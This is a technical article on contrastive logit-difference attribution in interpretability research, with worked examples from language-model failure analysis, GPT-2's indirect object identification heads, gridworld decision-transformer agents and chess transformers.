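Lipton finds something awkward in the question "Why did this happen rather than not happen?", because it is unclear what else would have been different. If Johnson hadn't won the race, he might have trained less, or someone else might have run faster. For a network, the action probabilities define "not forward" as a particular mixture of left and right. But an analyst interested specifically in left should still compare with left.

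### What Anthropic's attribution graphs compare

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrives at its next token. The method replaces MLP neurons with "features", which are units of a separately trained model and are often easier to interpret. It holds the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed, so the effects of features on one another and on the output add up, much as the terms do in direct logit attribution.

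*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the same algorithm and defines the output target as a token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector, so each output in the graph is compared with the average of the vocabulary. A graph usually has several outputs. By default, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for making these graphs, includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer account for 95 percent of the probability.

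Ameisen and colleagues also use probabilities, but to make their graphs readable. They remove the parts of a graph that have little influence on the outputs, weighting the influence on each output token by that token's probability. They take the absolute value of every effect before combining them, so a feature that raises two likely tokens equally gains influence from both. A comparison between those two tokens would give the feature zero.

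This affected the results of one of Hanna and Ameisen's experiments. They gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" will follow. The largest model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, had features for "accountant" that helped it choose "an". But these planning features carried only a small share of the total influence of the prompt on the output. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest ran through features that predict an article and raise the scores of both "a" and "an".

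Centring can't cancel this shared support, because the average token is not an article. The graph mostly explains why the model produced an article at all. To find out why it chose "an", an analyst would compare it with "a", which *circuit-tracer* can do by using the difference between their logits as the target.

### Comparing a mistake with the correct answer

When a model gets something wrong, the obvious alternative is the correct answer. Positive contributions then push the model toward the error, and negative ones push it toward the correct answer. But a wrong answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and it isn't always clear which token was the mistake or what should have replaced it.

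Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied this problem in 926 failures by small Qwen3 models. The failures came from four benchmarks that test instruction following (IFEval), carrying out tasks with tools (GAIA2), mathematics (MATH) and coding (EvalPlus). They divided the logit differences using AttnLRP, a method that passes a score backwards through the network one layer at a time. They credited the text's tokens and the network's internal state at each layer and position, but not individual heads or neurons.

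The mistake was defined as the earliest token at which the model left a correct path. Four large language models each proposed a token, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with detailed figures, at least two models chose the same token in 56 to 74 percent of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87 to 89 percent. The human check matters because a comparison three tokens away from the mistake would explain a different choice.

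To find the alternative, they followed these steps:

1. Look at the model's ten most likely tokens at that point and take the highest-ranked one that would plausibly lead to a more correct continuation.
2. If there is none, look for one among the ten most likely tokens of a larger model from the same family.
3. If that fails too, have a person infer a suitable token. If several would do, take the one that the original model ranks highest.

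The alternative also had to pass a recovery test, in which replacing the mistake with it had to bring the answer back to a correct path. Finally, the wrong token's logit had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. Rounding can shift logits by up to about 0.5, so a smaller gap might not reflect a real preference.

| Benchmark | Failures | Average input length in tokens | No valid alternative found | Kept for analysis |
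|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 54 | 67.3% | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 12,374 | 68% | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 116 | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 169 | 36.8% | 19.6% |

Only about a fifth of the failures survived. The search for an alternative removed the most cases on every benchmark except EvalPlus, where the annotators couldn't identify the wrong token in 43.3 percent of cases. The reported losses don't exactly match the survival rates, so they show only roughly where cases dropped out.

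For the failures that remained, input attribution alone revealed a likely cause in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that the model gave too little weight to relevant tokens. In one case, the instructions banned commas, but the smallest model wrote one after "In the land of thy golden halls". Tan and colleagues compared the comma with "and". The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted against the comma, as it clearly did in a larger model, but it did not in the smallest one.

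Giving too much weight to irrelevant tokens was also common, especially on EvalPlus and GAIA2. On MATH, many errors remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the layers. One model wrote that $(1.0175)^{20}$ was about 1.4 and then chose "0" as the next digit instead of "1". Highlighting parts of the prompt does little to explain how a network got a multiplication wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that such cases require analyzing individual neurons.

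These categories involve a good deal of judgement. Two annotators judged whether the attribution explained each failure. Before discussing their criteria, they agreed on 71 percent of IFEval cases but only about half of MATH and EvalPlus cases. Agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88 percent afterwards. A test on 60 failures gives better evidence that the highlighted tokens mattered. In every case, hiding the highest-ranked tokens, an average of only 1.7, made the model stop choosing the wrong token.

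Fixing the pair of tokens also made it possible to compare models. Larger models usually shifted towards the correct token on the IFEval prompts that the smallest model failed, and the instructions began to count against the incorrect token. Using the runner-up as the alternative would not have allowed this comparison, because each model might have had a different runner-up.

The recovery test makes the comparisons clean, but it also selects mistakes that depend on a single token. If a model can't solve a problem at all, replacing one token won't correct its answer, so the test excludes that failure. The results therefore provide little evidence about errors caused by a lack of ability or by many small missteps.

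Tan and colleagues checked whether the choice of alternative mattered by trying three others in each of 12 cases. On average, 7.51 of the 10 input tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same, which suggests that their general conclusions don't depend on finding one perfect alternative. But a large overlap is not surprising, because the wrong token was the same in every comparison and the count left out tokens that favoured the alternative. The check covered only input tokens, and the credit given to heads or neurons could change more or less.

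### Actions that take several tokens

A language model agent acts by writing text, so calling a tool usually takes many tokens. Suppose the model can write either `send_email` or `send_message`, and the two names share their tokens up to the last word. The simplest approach is to compare "email" with "message", the first tokens that differ. The text before them is identical, so both logits come from the same final residual stream, and the components' contributions add up as they do for a one-token action.

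This is close to what Tan and colleagues did on GAIA2. They had models locate the agent's errors and mark the first token of the wrong tool name or argument. If the agent had considered the action in its reasoning before making the call, the models were to mark the call and not the reasoning.

That rule gives a clear place to compare, but the agent may have made its decision earlier. If it has already written "I should email her", the word "email" in the tool call may be mostly copied from that sentence. The analyst would then find the heads that copied the word rather than the ones that led the agent to choose email.

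The first difference can also be a minor consequence of a choice that only becomes visible later. For example, "an accountant" and "a banker" differ first in the article, which depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen found that switching off the features for the planned word made the model less likely to write "an" where it was correct. But when they blocked effects passing through other features, the planning features had much less influence. Direct contributions to the gap between "an" and "a" would therefore understate the role of the planned word.

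Several actions may also share a first token. If `send_email` and `send_message` both begin with "send", comparing "send" with "delete" treats them as one action. That comparison works for explaining why the agent sent something, but not why it sent an email.

The other approach is to compare the probabilities of the complete sequences. For sequences $A$ and $B$ that follow the same prompt, the difference is

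$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}) - \sum_t \log p(b_t \mid b_{<t})$$

$a_{<t}$ means the prompt and the tokens of $A$ before position $t$. If the two actions begin with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel. The first differing tokens contribute an ordinary logit difference. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, so the analyst has to run it on both, and there is no longer a single residual stream to divide among components. Each later term is a log-probability, so by the identity above it compares a token with every other token that could have come next.

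The software library Inseq includes a tool for comparing sequences, which its *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* demonstrates on a model translating "I said hi to the manager" into Italian. The model prefers the masculine article in "il manager" to the feminine one in "la manager", and Inseq measures this preference at 70 percent. The tool runs the model on each version with that version's own preceding words. In this case, the choice of article has almost no effect on the words that follow, so the first difference accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two versions.

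Inseq compares the sequences position by position, which works for "il" and "la" because everything else lines up. If one tool call has an extra token near the start, every later comparison would pair unrelated tokens. Inseq also suggests multiplying the differences in probability to score a longer span. But if "manager" is equally probable in both versions, that difference is zero and so is the product, however much more probable "il" was than "la". Adding differences in log-probability avoids this.

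Even a correct comparison of whole sequences can mislead when one action can take many forms. Suppose an agent has a 60 percent chance of sending an email, divided equally among 1,000 possible wordings, and a 40 percent chance of deleting a file with one fixed command. Each email has a probability of only 0.0006, so the deletion command's log-probability is about 6.5 higher than any one email's, even though the agent is more likely to send an email. Length causes a similar bias, since every extra token that isn't certain lowers a sequence's probability. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reduces this bias, but the comparison then measures which text is more predictable per token.

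To compare the actions themselves, an analyst would have to add up the probabilities of all the emails before taking the logarithm. The emails are again a named set, but its members are whole texts, and there are usually too many to list. Tan and colleagues leave comparisons between phrases or reasoning steps to future work. They want these comparisons mainly because errors build up over several steps.

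## Computing the comparison step by step

After choosing two tokens to compare, an analyst runs the model once and computes one dot product per component. The main complication, which the earlier examples left out, is the rescaling that most transformers apply just before the unembedding.

GPT-2 uses a form of rescaling called layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean of the final residual stream's entries from each entry and divides the result by the entries' standard deviation, $\sigma$. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a simpler version that skips the subtraction and usually has no bias.

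Only the division by $\sigma$ prevents the logits from splitting into one independent term per component, because every component affects $\sigma$. The usual solution is to record $\sigma$ from a run and treat it as a constant, which makes the sum of the terms exact again for that run.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the prompt and store what each component adds to the residual stream at the position where the model predicts the next token. Store each attention head's output separately.
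2. Store $\sigma$ from the same run and position.
3. Fold the normalisation layer's learned parameters into the unembedding. Multiply each entry of every unembedding vector by the matching learned weight. The learned biases become a constant for each token, $k_a$, which the model adds to that token's logit on every prompt.
4. Subtract the comparison token's folded vector from the chosen token's folded vector to get a single vector, $d$.
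5. Subtract the average entry of each component's output from that output (skip this for RMSNorm), take the dot product with $d$, and divide by $\sigma$.
6. Do the same for the embeddings and for the biases of the attention and MLP layers, then add the difference between the two tokens' constants.
7. Check that all the terms add up to the logit difference the model actually produced.

In symbols,

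$$z_a - z_b = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_c d\cdot(o_c-\bar o_c) + (k_a-k_b)$$

where $\bar o_c$ is the average entry of $o_c$ and the sum includes the embeddings and layer biases.

The last step catches most programming errors, such as a missing bias or a $\sigma$ from the wrong position. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a widely used open-source interpretability library, runs a similar check and finds that the dot product of $d$ with the whole rescaled residual stream averages 3.552 over eight prompts, the same as the observed logit difference. Passing the check doesn't show that the analyst chose a sensible comparison.

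According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, the normalisation scale belongs to the residual stream as a whole, so the library applies the stored value to every component's output. Normalising each output separately would rescale them all to the same size, giving a tiny output as much weight as a huge one.

### A worked example

Suppose the frozen scale is 2, and the folded unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for the chosen action and (1, −1) for the comparison action. Also suppose there are no biases and the normalisation doesn't subtract an average. Subtracting the comparison action's vector from the chosen action's vector gives $d$ = (0, 2).

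| Component | Output | Added to chosen action | Added to comparison action | Added to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (8, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Q | (0, 3) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| S | (2, −1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Total | (10, 2) | 6 | 4 | 2 |

For Q, the dot product with $d$ is 0 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6, and dividing by 2 gives 3. P has the largest raw contribution but adds nothing to the difference. S is the only component that opposes the choice. Its raw contribution to the chosen action is small and positive, but it adds three times as much to the comparison action.

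If the scale were 4, every number in the last three columns would be half as large, but the signs and the ranking would stay the same. An error in the scale therefore matters little when an analyst compares components on one prompt. It matters more when they compare prompts, or when they ask what would happen without P, because P's large output would help determine the scale in a real network.

### Splitting a head by token and an MLP layer by neuron

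An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. If $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $m_j$ is that position's value vector after the head's final matrix, the head's contribution splits into

$$\frac{d\cdot o_{\text{head}}}{\sigma} = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\frac{d\cdot m_j}{\sigma}$$

(For layer normalisation, the analyst also subtracts the average entry of each $m_j$.)

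Suppose Q is a head that attends to three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | $m_j$ | Added to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | (0, 12) | 3 |
| Second | 0.60 | (0, 0.5) | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.15 | (0, −2) | −0.3 |

The second token gets most of the attention but supplies only a tenth of Q's contribution, so an attention map alone would point to the wrong token. The split also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to these tokens.

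An MLP layer's contribution splits by neuron in the same way. Each neuron's contribution is its activation times the dot product of its output vector with $d$, divided by $\sigma$. If S is an MLP layer, its contribution of −1 might consist of +1 from one neuron and −2 from another.

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, applied this to a small transformer that classifies elliptic curves, a kind of equation studied in number theory, as rank 0 or rank 1. With two classes, only one comparison is possible. Konda found 20 neurons in the last MLP layer that were enough to tell the classes apart almost perfectly. Together, they added an average of 9.71 to rank 0's lead over rank 1 for rank 0 curves and 1.19 for rank 1 curves.

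So these neurons favoured rank 0 on average even for rank-1 curves, which the model classified correctly about 99 percent of the time. The rest of the network or its biases must have pushed the output towards rank 1. A table of only the 20 neurons would not explain the model's rank-1 answers.

Konda also ranked the neurons by the size of their output weights along $d$, ignoring their activations. The combined contribution of the top five neurons separated the two classes no better than chance. A neuron with a large weight may rarely activate or may activate equally for both classes.

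### "Mary" or "John"

The best-known use of logit differences in a language model is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes a sentence in which one person gives something to another, a task they called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should choose "Mary", the indirect object, and the natural comparison token is "John".

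Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts from 15 templates. The correct name's logit was higher than the other name's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time, but its average probability was 49 percent, because other words could also come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for the same model, 79.7 percent, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the name has a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary.

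For one similar prompt in the TransformerLens tutorial, "Mary" had a probability of 70.1 percent, "the" had 4.7 percent and "John" had 4.5 percent. Comparing "Mary" with the runner-up, "the", would mostly have shown why the model chose a name over an article. Comparing "Mary" with "John" instead cancels whatever supports names in general and leaves what distinguishes the two people.

Wang and colleagues found three heads that strongly favoured the correct name: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) These "name movers" put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time,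 compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the logits of those names, including the correct one. Wang and colleagues speculate that these "negative name movers" make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people, and let the change reach the logits only directly or through later MLP layers. The TransformerLens tutorial uses the simpler procedure above on its eight prompts. Its results also show heads 9.6 and 9.9 contributing the most toward the correct name, and 10.7 and 11.10 the most toward the wrong one. Head 10.7 contributes about −1.9, which multiplies the odds of the wrong name over the correct one by about seven.

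*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) reports the same four heads, but its prompts are nearly identical to the tutorial's, so the result adds little independent evidence.

In the tutorial, the MLP layers contribute almost nothing directly to the difference. But when Wang and colleagues disabled every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. So a model may still need a component whose direct contribution is near zero.

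### Carrying the difference back to earlier components

The name movers also depend on earlier heads. Four of these, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, attend mainly to the second "John" and steer the name movers' attention away from the first. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. None of the four was among the heads with the largest direct effects.

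One way to credit such heads is to multiply each component's output by the gradient of the logit difference:

$$o_c\cdot\nabla_{o_c}(z_a-z_b)$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. If a component affects the logits only directly and the normalization scale is frozen, the product of its gradient and its output equals its contrastive contribution. For earlier components, the gradient also includes their effects through later layers.

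The result approximates how much the logit difference would fall if the analyst set the component's output to zero. It would be exact if the later layers were linear, but the error can be large when they aren't. Suppose a component sends 3 to a later neuron, which subtracts 2 and, if the result is positive, adds it to the logit difference. The neuron adds 1, so removing the component would lower the difference by 1. But the gradient is 1 and the component's output is 3, so the method estimates a drop of 1 × 3 = 3.

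Attention can cause the opposite error. If a component has already pushed a later head's attention weight on one token close to 1, small changes to the component barely affect that weight. The component's gradient is then close to zero, even if removing the component would shift the head's attention to other tokens.

The scale $\sigma$ has to stay frozen during the backward pass too. Doubling the final residual stream would also double $\sigma$, so the normalised vector wouldn't change. If the gradient included the change in $\sigma$, the direct credits of all the terms in the residual stream would add up to zero, whatever the logit difference was.

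Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the logit difference and passes it back one layer at a time. At each layer, it divides the score among the layer's inputs, usually in proportion to how much each input contributed. It aims to keep the total the same at every layer.

This division is straightforward for a linear layer, but the nonlinear parts of a network need extra rules. In the neuron example, the basic rule gives 3 to the component and −2 to the neuron's bias. A version that divides the score only among the inputs gives 1 to the component. Both divisions add up to the neuron's output, so a correct total doesn't show that the credit is divided correctly.

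The choice of rules affects how much credit the S-inhibition heads get. These heads steer the name movers by changing the name movers' attention weights. Some versions of the rules hold attention weights fixed and pass all of a head's score to the values it averaged, so they give the S-inhibition heads almost no credit for this steering. AttnLRP, which Tan and colleagues used to study model failures, also passes some of the score back through the softmax that produces the weights.

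### Common reporting errors

Researchers often report a contribution as a percentage of the logit difference. In the worked example, Q supplies 150 percent and S supplies −50 percent, which is correct but easy to misread. These percentages also grow without limit as the difference approaches zero, which is a bigger problem. If two components contributed 3 and −2.9, the first would supply 3,000 percent of a difference of 0.1. If the difference were negative, a component that supported the correct answer would get a negative percentage.

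Such cases are common on harder prompts. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the correct name again, the average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time. Averaging percentages over such prompts would give too much weight to those with logit differences near zero. Suppose a head contributes 1 on each of two prompts, and the logit differences are 4 and 0.1. The head's percentages are 25 and 1,000, which average to 512.5 percent, but dividing its average contribution by the average logit difference gives about 49 percent.

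A percentage of the average can still hide wide variation between prompts. *some lessons learned from studying indirect object* describes follow-up experiments that kept only parts of GPT-2's normal processing. One altered version kept 50 percent of the original logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points, and another kept 22 percent, with a standard deviation of 64. If the values followed a bell curve, the second version would have given the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one on roughly a third of the prompts.

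Averages can also hide contributions with opposite signs. The TransformerLens tutorial uses each sentence twice, once with each person as the correct answer. GPT-2's constants favour "John" over "Mary" by about 1, whatever the sentence. This contribution is positive when "John" is correct and negative when "Mary" is, so it cancels in the average.

That is useful for studying how the model identifies the indirect object, but it can mislead someone trying to explain a single answer. The logit difference is almost the same when "Mary" is correct (3.34) as when "John" is (3.20), but without the constants, the components contribute about 4.3 in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

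The average also hides the variation among the eight prompts, whose logit differences range from 1.72 to 5.77. In all four pairs, the difference is larger when the correct answer is the person named second. With only four pairs, this could reflect the particular names or their order. Wang and colleagues used both orders in their templates, which helps separate the effect of the names from the effect of their order. Showing each prompt's contributions, or at least their spread, would reveal such patterns.

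Comparisons between prompts also depend on the normalisation scale. The same head output counts for half as much on a prompt where $\sigma$ is twice as large. Wang and colleagues left the scale out when they plotted the name movers' attention against how strongly they wrote each name. They acknowledge that omitting it isn't strictly correct, but say they got similar results when they tried to account for it.

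Library functions can handle the scale differently too. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), the function that divides credit for a logit difference uses the stored scale, but the logit-lens function can recalculate the scale at each layer. When it does, the difference between one layer's logit-lens reading and the next includes both what the layer added and the change in scale.

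TransformerLens' attribution function leaves out the bias constants $k_a$ and $k_b$, so its results may not add up to the observed difference until the analyst adds them. In *Add Direct Logit Attribution tool for TransformerBridge*, TravisHaa (2026) proposed a tool for the library's newer interface that also omits these constants. It won't run until the user turns on a compatibility mode that folds in the normalisation weights, because the vector $d$ would otherwise be wrong.

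The older loading function, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, centres the unembedding by default. Centring doesn't change the log-probabilities, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, so an analyst who doesn't know about the default may report contributions relative to the average token as if they were raw contributions. In the worked example, centring changes the two unembedding vectors to (0, 1) and (0, −1). P's contribution to the chosen action falls from 4 to 0 and S's from 0.5 to −0.5, while Q's stays at 1.5. The contributions of P, S and Q to the difference are still 0, −1 and 3.

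## Worked case of a gridworld agent choosing forward, left or right

Bloom and Colognese trained a gridworld agent with only three actions, so every comparison fits on a page. Their write-up is early and informal, but the network is small enough that a reader can check much of the arithmetic by hand.

### The task and the network

The agent earns up to 1 point for reaching the green goal square, and less the longer it takes. If it walks into a wall or an obstacle, it loses 1 point and the episode ends.

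The network is a decision transformer, which learns to imitate recorded games. Bloom and Colognese first trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent and saved the games it played while it was learning, including the bad ones. For each recorded move, the transformer received the number of points still to come in that game, called the reward-to-go, and learned to predict the action. After training, a researcher can enter any reward-to-go, and the network chooses actions typical of games that earned it. The agent therefore behaves in three different ways:

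| Reward-to-go | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids obstacles | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids the goal | yes | yes | no |

The agent could also earn −1 by walking into walls, but it didn't seem to learn this.

The analysed version has one layer, two heads and a residual stream with 128 entries. It receives two tokens, one for the reward-to-go and one for the agent's current view, and predicts the action from the view's token. The reward-to-go can therefore affect the action only if an attention head copies information about it to the view's token. The network has no normalisation, so there is no scale $\sigma$ to freeze.

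### Forward minus right

Bloom and Colognese measured most contributions along the vector $d$ of the previous section, which they call a preference direction. They mainly used forward minus right. They chose a difference because the softmax is shift invariant.

The agent sees a 7-by-7 area, and three numeric codes describe each square, one each for the object on it, its colour and its state (such as whether a door is open). The embedding multiplies each code by a learned vector. The dot product of that vector with the preference direction is how much each unit of the code adds to forward's lead over right. For the square directly ahead of the agent, this dot product is 0.27 for the object code and −0.742 for the colour code.

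| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Added to forward minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.54 − 3.71 = −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 1.62 − 1.484 = 0.136 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 2.16 − 0.742 = 1.42 |

A wall ahead multiplies the odds of turning right over going forward by about 24, and the goal multiplies the odds of going forward by about 4. An obstacle has almost the same effect as an empty square. These figures cover only one of the 49 squares that contribute to the odds.

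The codes are arbitrary labels, but the network receives them as quantities, so its input for an obstacle (6) is three quarters of its input for a goal (8). Bloom and Colognese say this encoding is why the agent responds much more strongly to walls than to obstacles. Early versions of the agent even avoided the goal along with the obstacles, until Bloom and Colognese gave the final steps of each game more weight in training.

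The encoding can't be the whole explanation, though. If the colour weight had been −1.35, an obstacle would have contributed −1.08 and the goal 0.81, so this one square could have discouraged collisions and still favoured the goal. The table of behaviours suggests another reason. The agent should avoid walls whatever the reward-to-go, but whether it should avoid obstacles depends on the reward-to-go, which the view's embedding can't take into account. Only the attention heads, or components after them, can do that. Bloom later commented, without giving figures, that a better encoding had produced mostly similar results, which fits this explanation.

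### From one pair of actions to all three

Bloom and Colognese also measured the embedding of the reward-to-go. Its dot product was about 1.13 with forward minus right and about −0.16 with right minus left. The remaining comparison follows from these two, because the right-hand vector cancels:

$$u_{\text{forward}} - u_{\text{left}} = (u_{\text{forward}} - u_{\text{right}}) + (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{left}})$$

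The dot product with forward minus left is therefore 1.13 − 0.16, or about 0.97. The embedding pushes the decision towards forward over either turn by nearly the same amount and has little effect on the choice between left and right.

The same addition works for any component and any number of actions. With $n$ actions there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, but an analyst can compare every other action with one fixed action and get the remaining pairs by subtraction, which requires only $n-1$ numbers per component. This agent has three actions, so the analyst needs two numbers per component, and comparing a single pair gives only one of them.

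The reward-to-go token's embedding contributes zero directly to the decision, because the network reads the action from the other token. The embedding would add 1.13 only if a head copied it to that token unchanged and with full attention. A real head multiplies the embedding by its own matrices, which could shrink the contribution or reverse its sign.

Bloom and Colognese acknowledge that using one pair loses some information, but they considered it good enough because the logits for left and right were strongly correlated. If those two logits differ by a constant, forward minus right and forward minus left rise and fall together. But a correlation between the raw logits is weak evidence of this, because a shift shared by both logits can produce it. Suppose the logits for left are 9, 5 and 1 in three positions, and those for right are 8, 5 and 2. The correlation is perfect, yet left has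 the higher logit in the first position and right has the higher one in the last. It would be better to check how much the gap between left and right varies compared with the gap between forward and right.

Even if the gap between left and right is small and steady, components could be making large contributions to it that cancel. One head might add 2 to left minus right while the MLP layer subtracts 2. An analyst who looked only at forward minus right would be misled about what both components do.

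Comparing only one pair of actions is least useful when the agent has to decide which way to turn. If an obstacle blocks the way, forward minus right may explain why the agent turned but not why it turned left. Bloom and Colognese noticed that their agent tends to move around the grid clockwise, and they say they don't fully understand why. Explaining this would also require right minus left.

### Switching off each component

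To see what each component did, Bloom and Colognese replaced its output with its average. They got similar results when they used zero instead.

| Component | Behaviour it appears responsible for | Agent's behaviour without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | Avoiding the goal from above at a reward-to-go of −1 or 0 | Enters the goal from above at −1 |
| Head 1 | Avoiding obstacles at a reward-to-go of 0 or more | Hits obstacles at 0.9 |
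| MLP layer | Avoiding the goal from the left at −1 | Approaches the goal from the left at −1 |

They credit wall avoidance and goal seeking mostly to the embedding of the view, as the arithmetic above suggests.

Head 1 avoids obstacles by changing what it attends to. When the square ahead is empty, it can attend to the reward-to-go, which favours going forward. When anything else is ahead, it attends to the view instead, which removes that effect. High object codes in the view then lower the forward logit further.

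Removing either head also weakened the MLP layer's contribution against going forward, because the MLP layer amplifies the heads' output. A table of direct contributions would attribute that extra contribution to the MLP layer, even though it depends on the heads.

Bloom and Colognese call their work a proof of concept and don't consider any of it rigorous evidence. They explored positions by playing the game themselves, so they could have missed counterexamples, and they chose training settings that would make the network easier to interpret. They found that different components keep the agent off the goal depending on the direction it comes from, so "goal avoidance" may be a collection of rules tied to particular positions. The goal was always in the same corner, which would have made such rules easy to learn.

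### A later agent with seven actions

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (2023) introduces Bloom's next agent, MemoryDT, which is closer to a language model. It has three layers with eight heads each, uses normalisation and takes several past steps as input. Its encoding gives every object its own yes-or-no input, which removes the false ordering of goals and obstacles.

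In its task, the agent sees a ball or a key at the start, walks down a corridor, and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. Although MemoryDT can choose among seven actions, the task has only one real decision, so left minus right is the natural comparison. Bloom changed the object at the start and measured how much of the resulting change in the logit difference each component could restore:

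$$\frac{\text{patched difference} - \text{corrupt difference}}{\text{clean difference} - \text{corrupt difference}}$$

In one case, the clean difference was −0.066, so the agent had almost no preference. Changing the object moved the difference to −8.275, a strong preference for right. Percentages of the original difference would have been useless here because it was so close to zero, so this score divides by the change of about 8.2 instead. The post reports promising leads but no complete circuit.

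In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) used the same comparison to test a direction in the network's embeddings that seemed to represent the starting object. They predicted that adding two decoy keys to a view containing a ball, or two decoy balls to one containing a key, would make the agent act as if it had seen the other object. The two decoys usually changed left minus right by 80 to 90 percent as much as swapping the real object did. The effect of a single decoy was much less predictable. In one setting, it was 43 percent of the swap's effect with the decoy in one place and only 3 percent with it in another.

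Changing the embedding directly along the proposed direction gave similar curves, which is good evidence that the decoys had their effect through that direction. But this change didn't always reverse the decision. With one arrangement of the objects and a high reward-to-go, the agent preferred the same turn whichever starting object the direction indicated.

Left minus right suits this task because changing the starting object should always reverse the correct turn. The comparison doesn't measure whether the agent turns at all. At a reward-to-go of 0, MemoryDT also gives some probability to actions that are useless here, such as dropping an object, and a component could affect those probabilities without changing the comparison.

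### Comparisons in chess and robot control

Chess offers many more alternatives than the gridworld. Maia-3, a transformer trained to play like humans of different strengths, assigns logits to 4,352 possible moves. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2*, Litman (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. Removing one head lowered the fork's logit by an average of 2.94, while removing any other head in that layer changed it by at most 0.14. With that one head removed, the fork also stopped being the top move in 62 of 100 positions. This shows that the head affected the choice, which the drop in the fork's logit alone wouldn't prove.

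The head looked like a fork detector until Litman measured its effect on other moves in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*. Removing the head raised the logit of pawn forks by only 0.10, so it had little to do with forks in general. Removing it also raised the logit of pointless knight moves by 0.78, so the head normally suppresses them. Litman now describes it as a "knight auditor" that raises the logits of good knight moves and lowers those of bad ones. If the comparison move were a pointless knight move, the head's attribution score would include both its support for the fork and its suppression of the comparison move.

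In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Litman defends measuring one move's logit, arguing that it has a meaning independent of the other moves. Litman removes each head in turn and averages the heads' layers, weighting each head by the absolute change its removal causes in the move's logit. As the skill setting rises from 700 to 2500, this average moves 0.850 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.337 layers deeper for the best other move on the same board, a difference of 0.513.

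Litman chooses the comparison moves once, at a setting of 1500, so they can't change as the skill setting rises. But Litman subtracts two average depths rather than dividing up the difference between two logits. If a late head added more to every move's logit at higher skill settings, the average would move deeper for every kind of move without directly affecting which one the network chose. Litman found that the average did move deeper, even for quiet moves and blunders. Measuring each head's effect on the difference between the fork's logit and another move's would show how much of this shift concerns the choice.

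Researchers can also check for a shared shift by measuring the logits of actions that a head shouldn't affect. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* did this for the grid-puzzle transformer. Replacing one column head's output with its average changed logits by 1.426 for the placements the head was expected to suppress, but by only −0.170 for control placements.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) sets up the comparison by selecting puzzles in which the Leela chess network gives similar weight to two first moves but strongly favors a particular continuation after each. It then patches the squares involved in each line of play separately to test how the network handles the two options. The network seemed to process the two lines largely independently.

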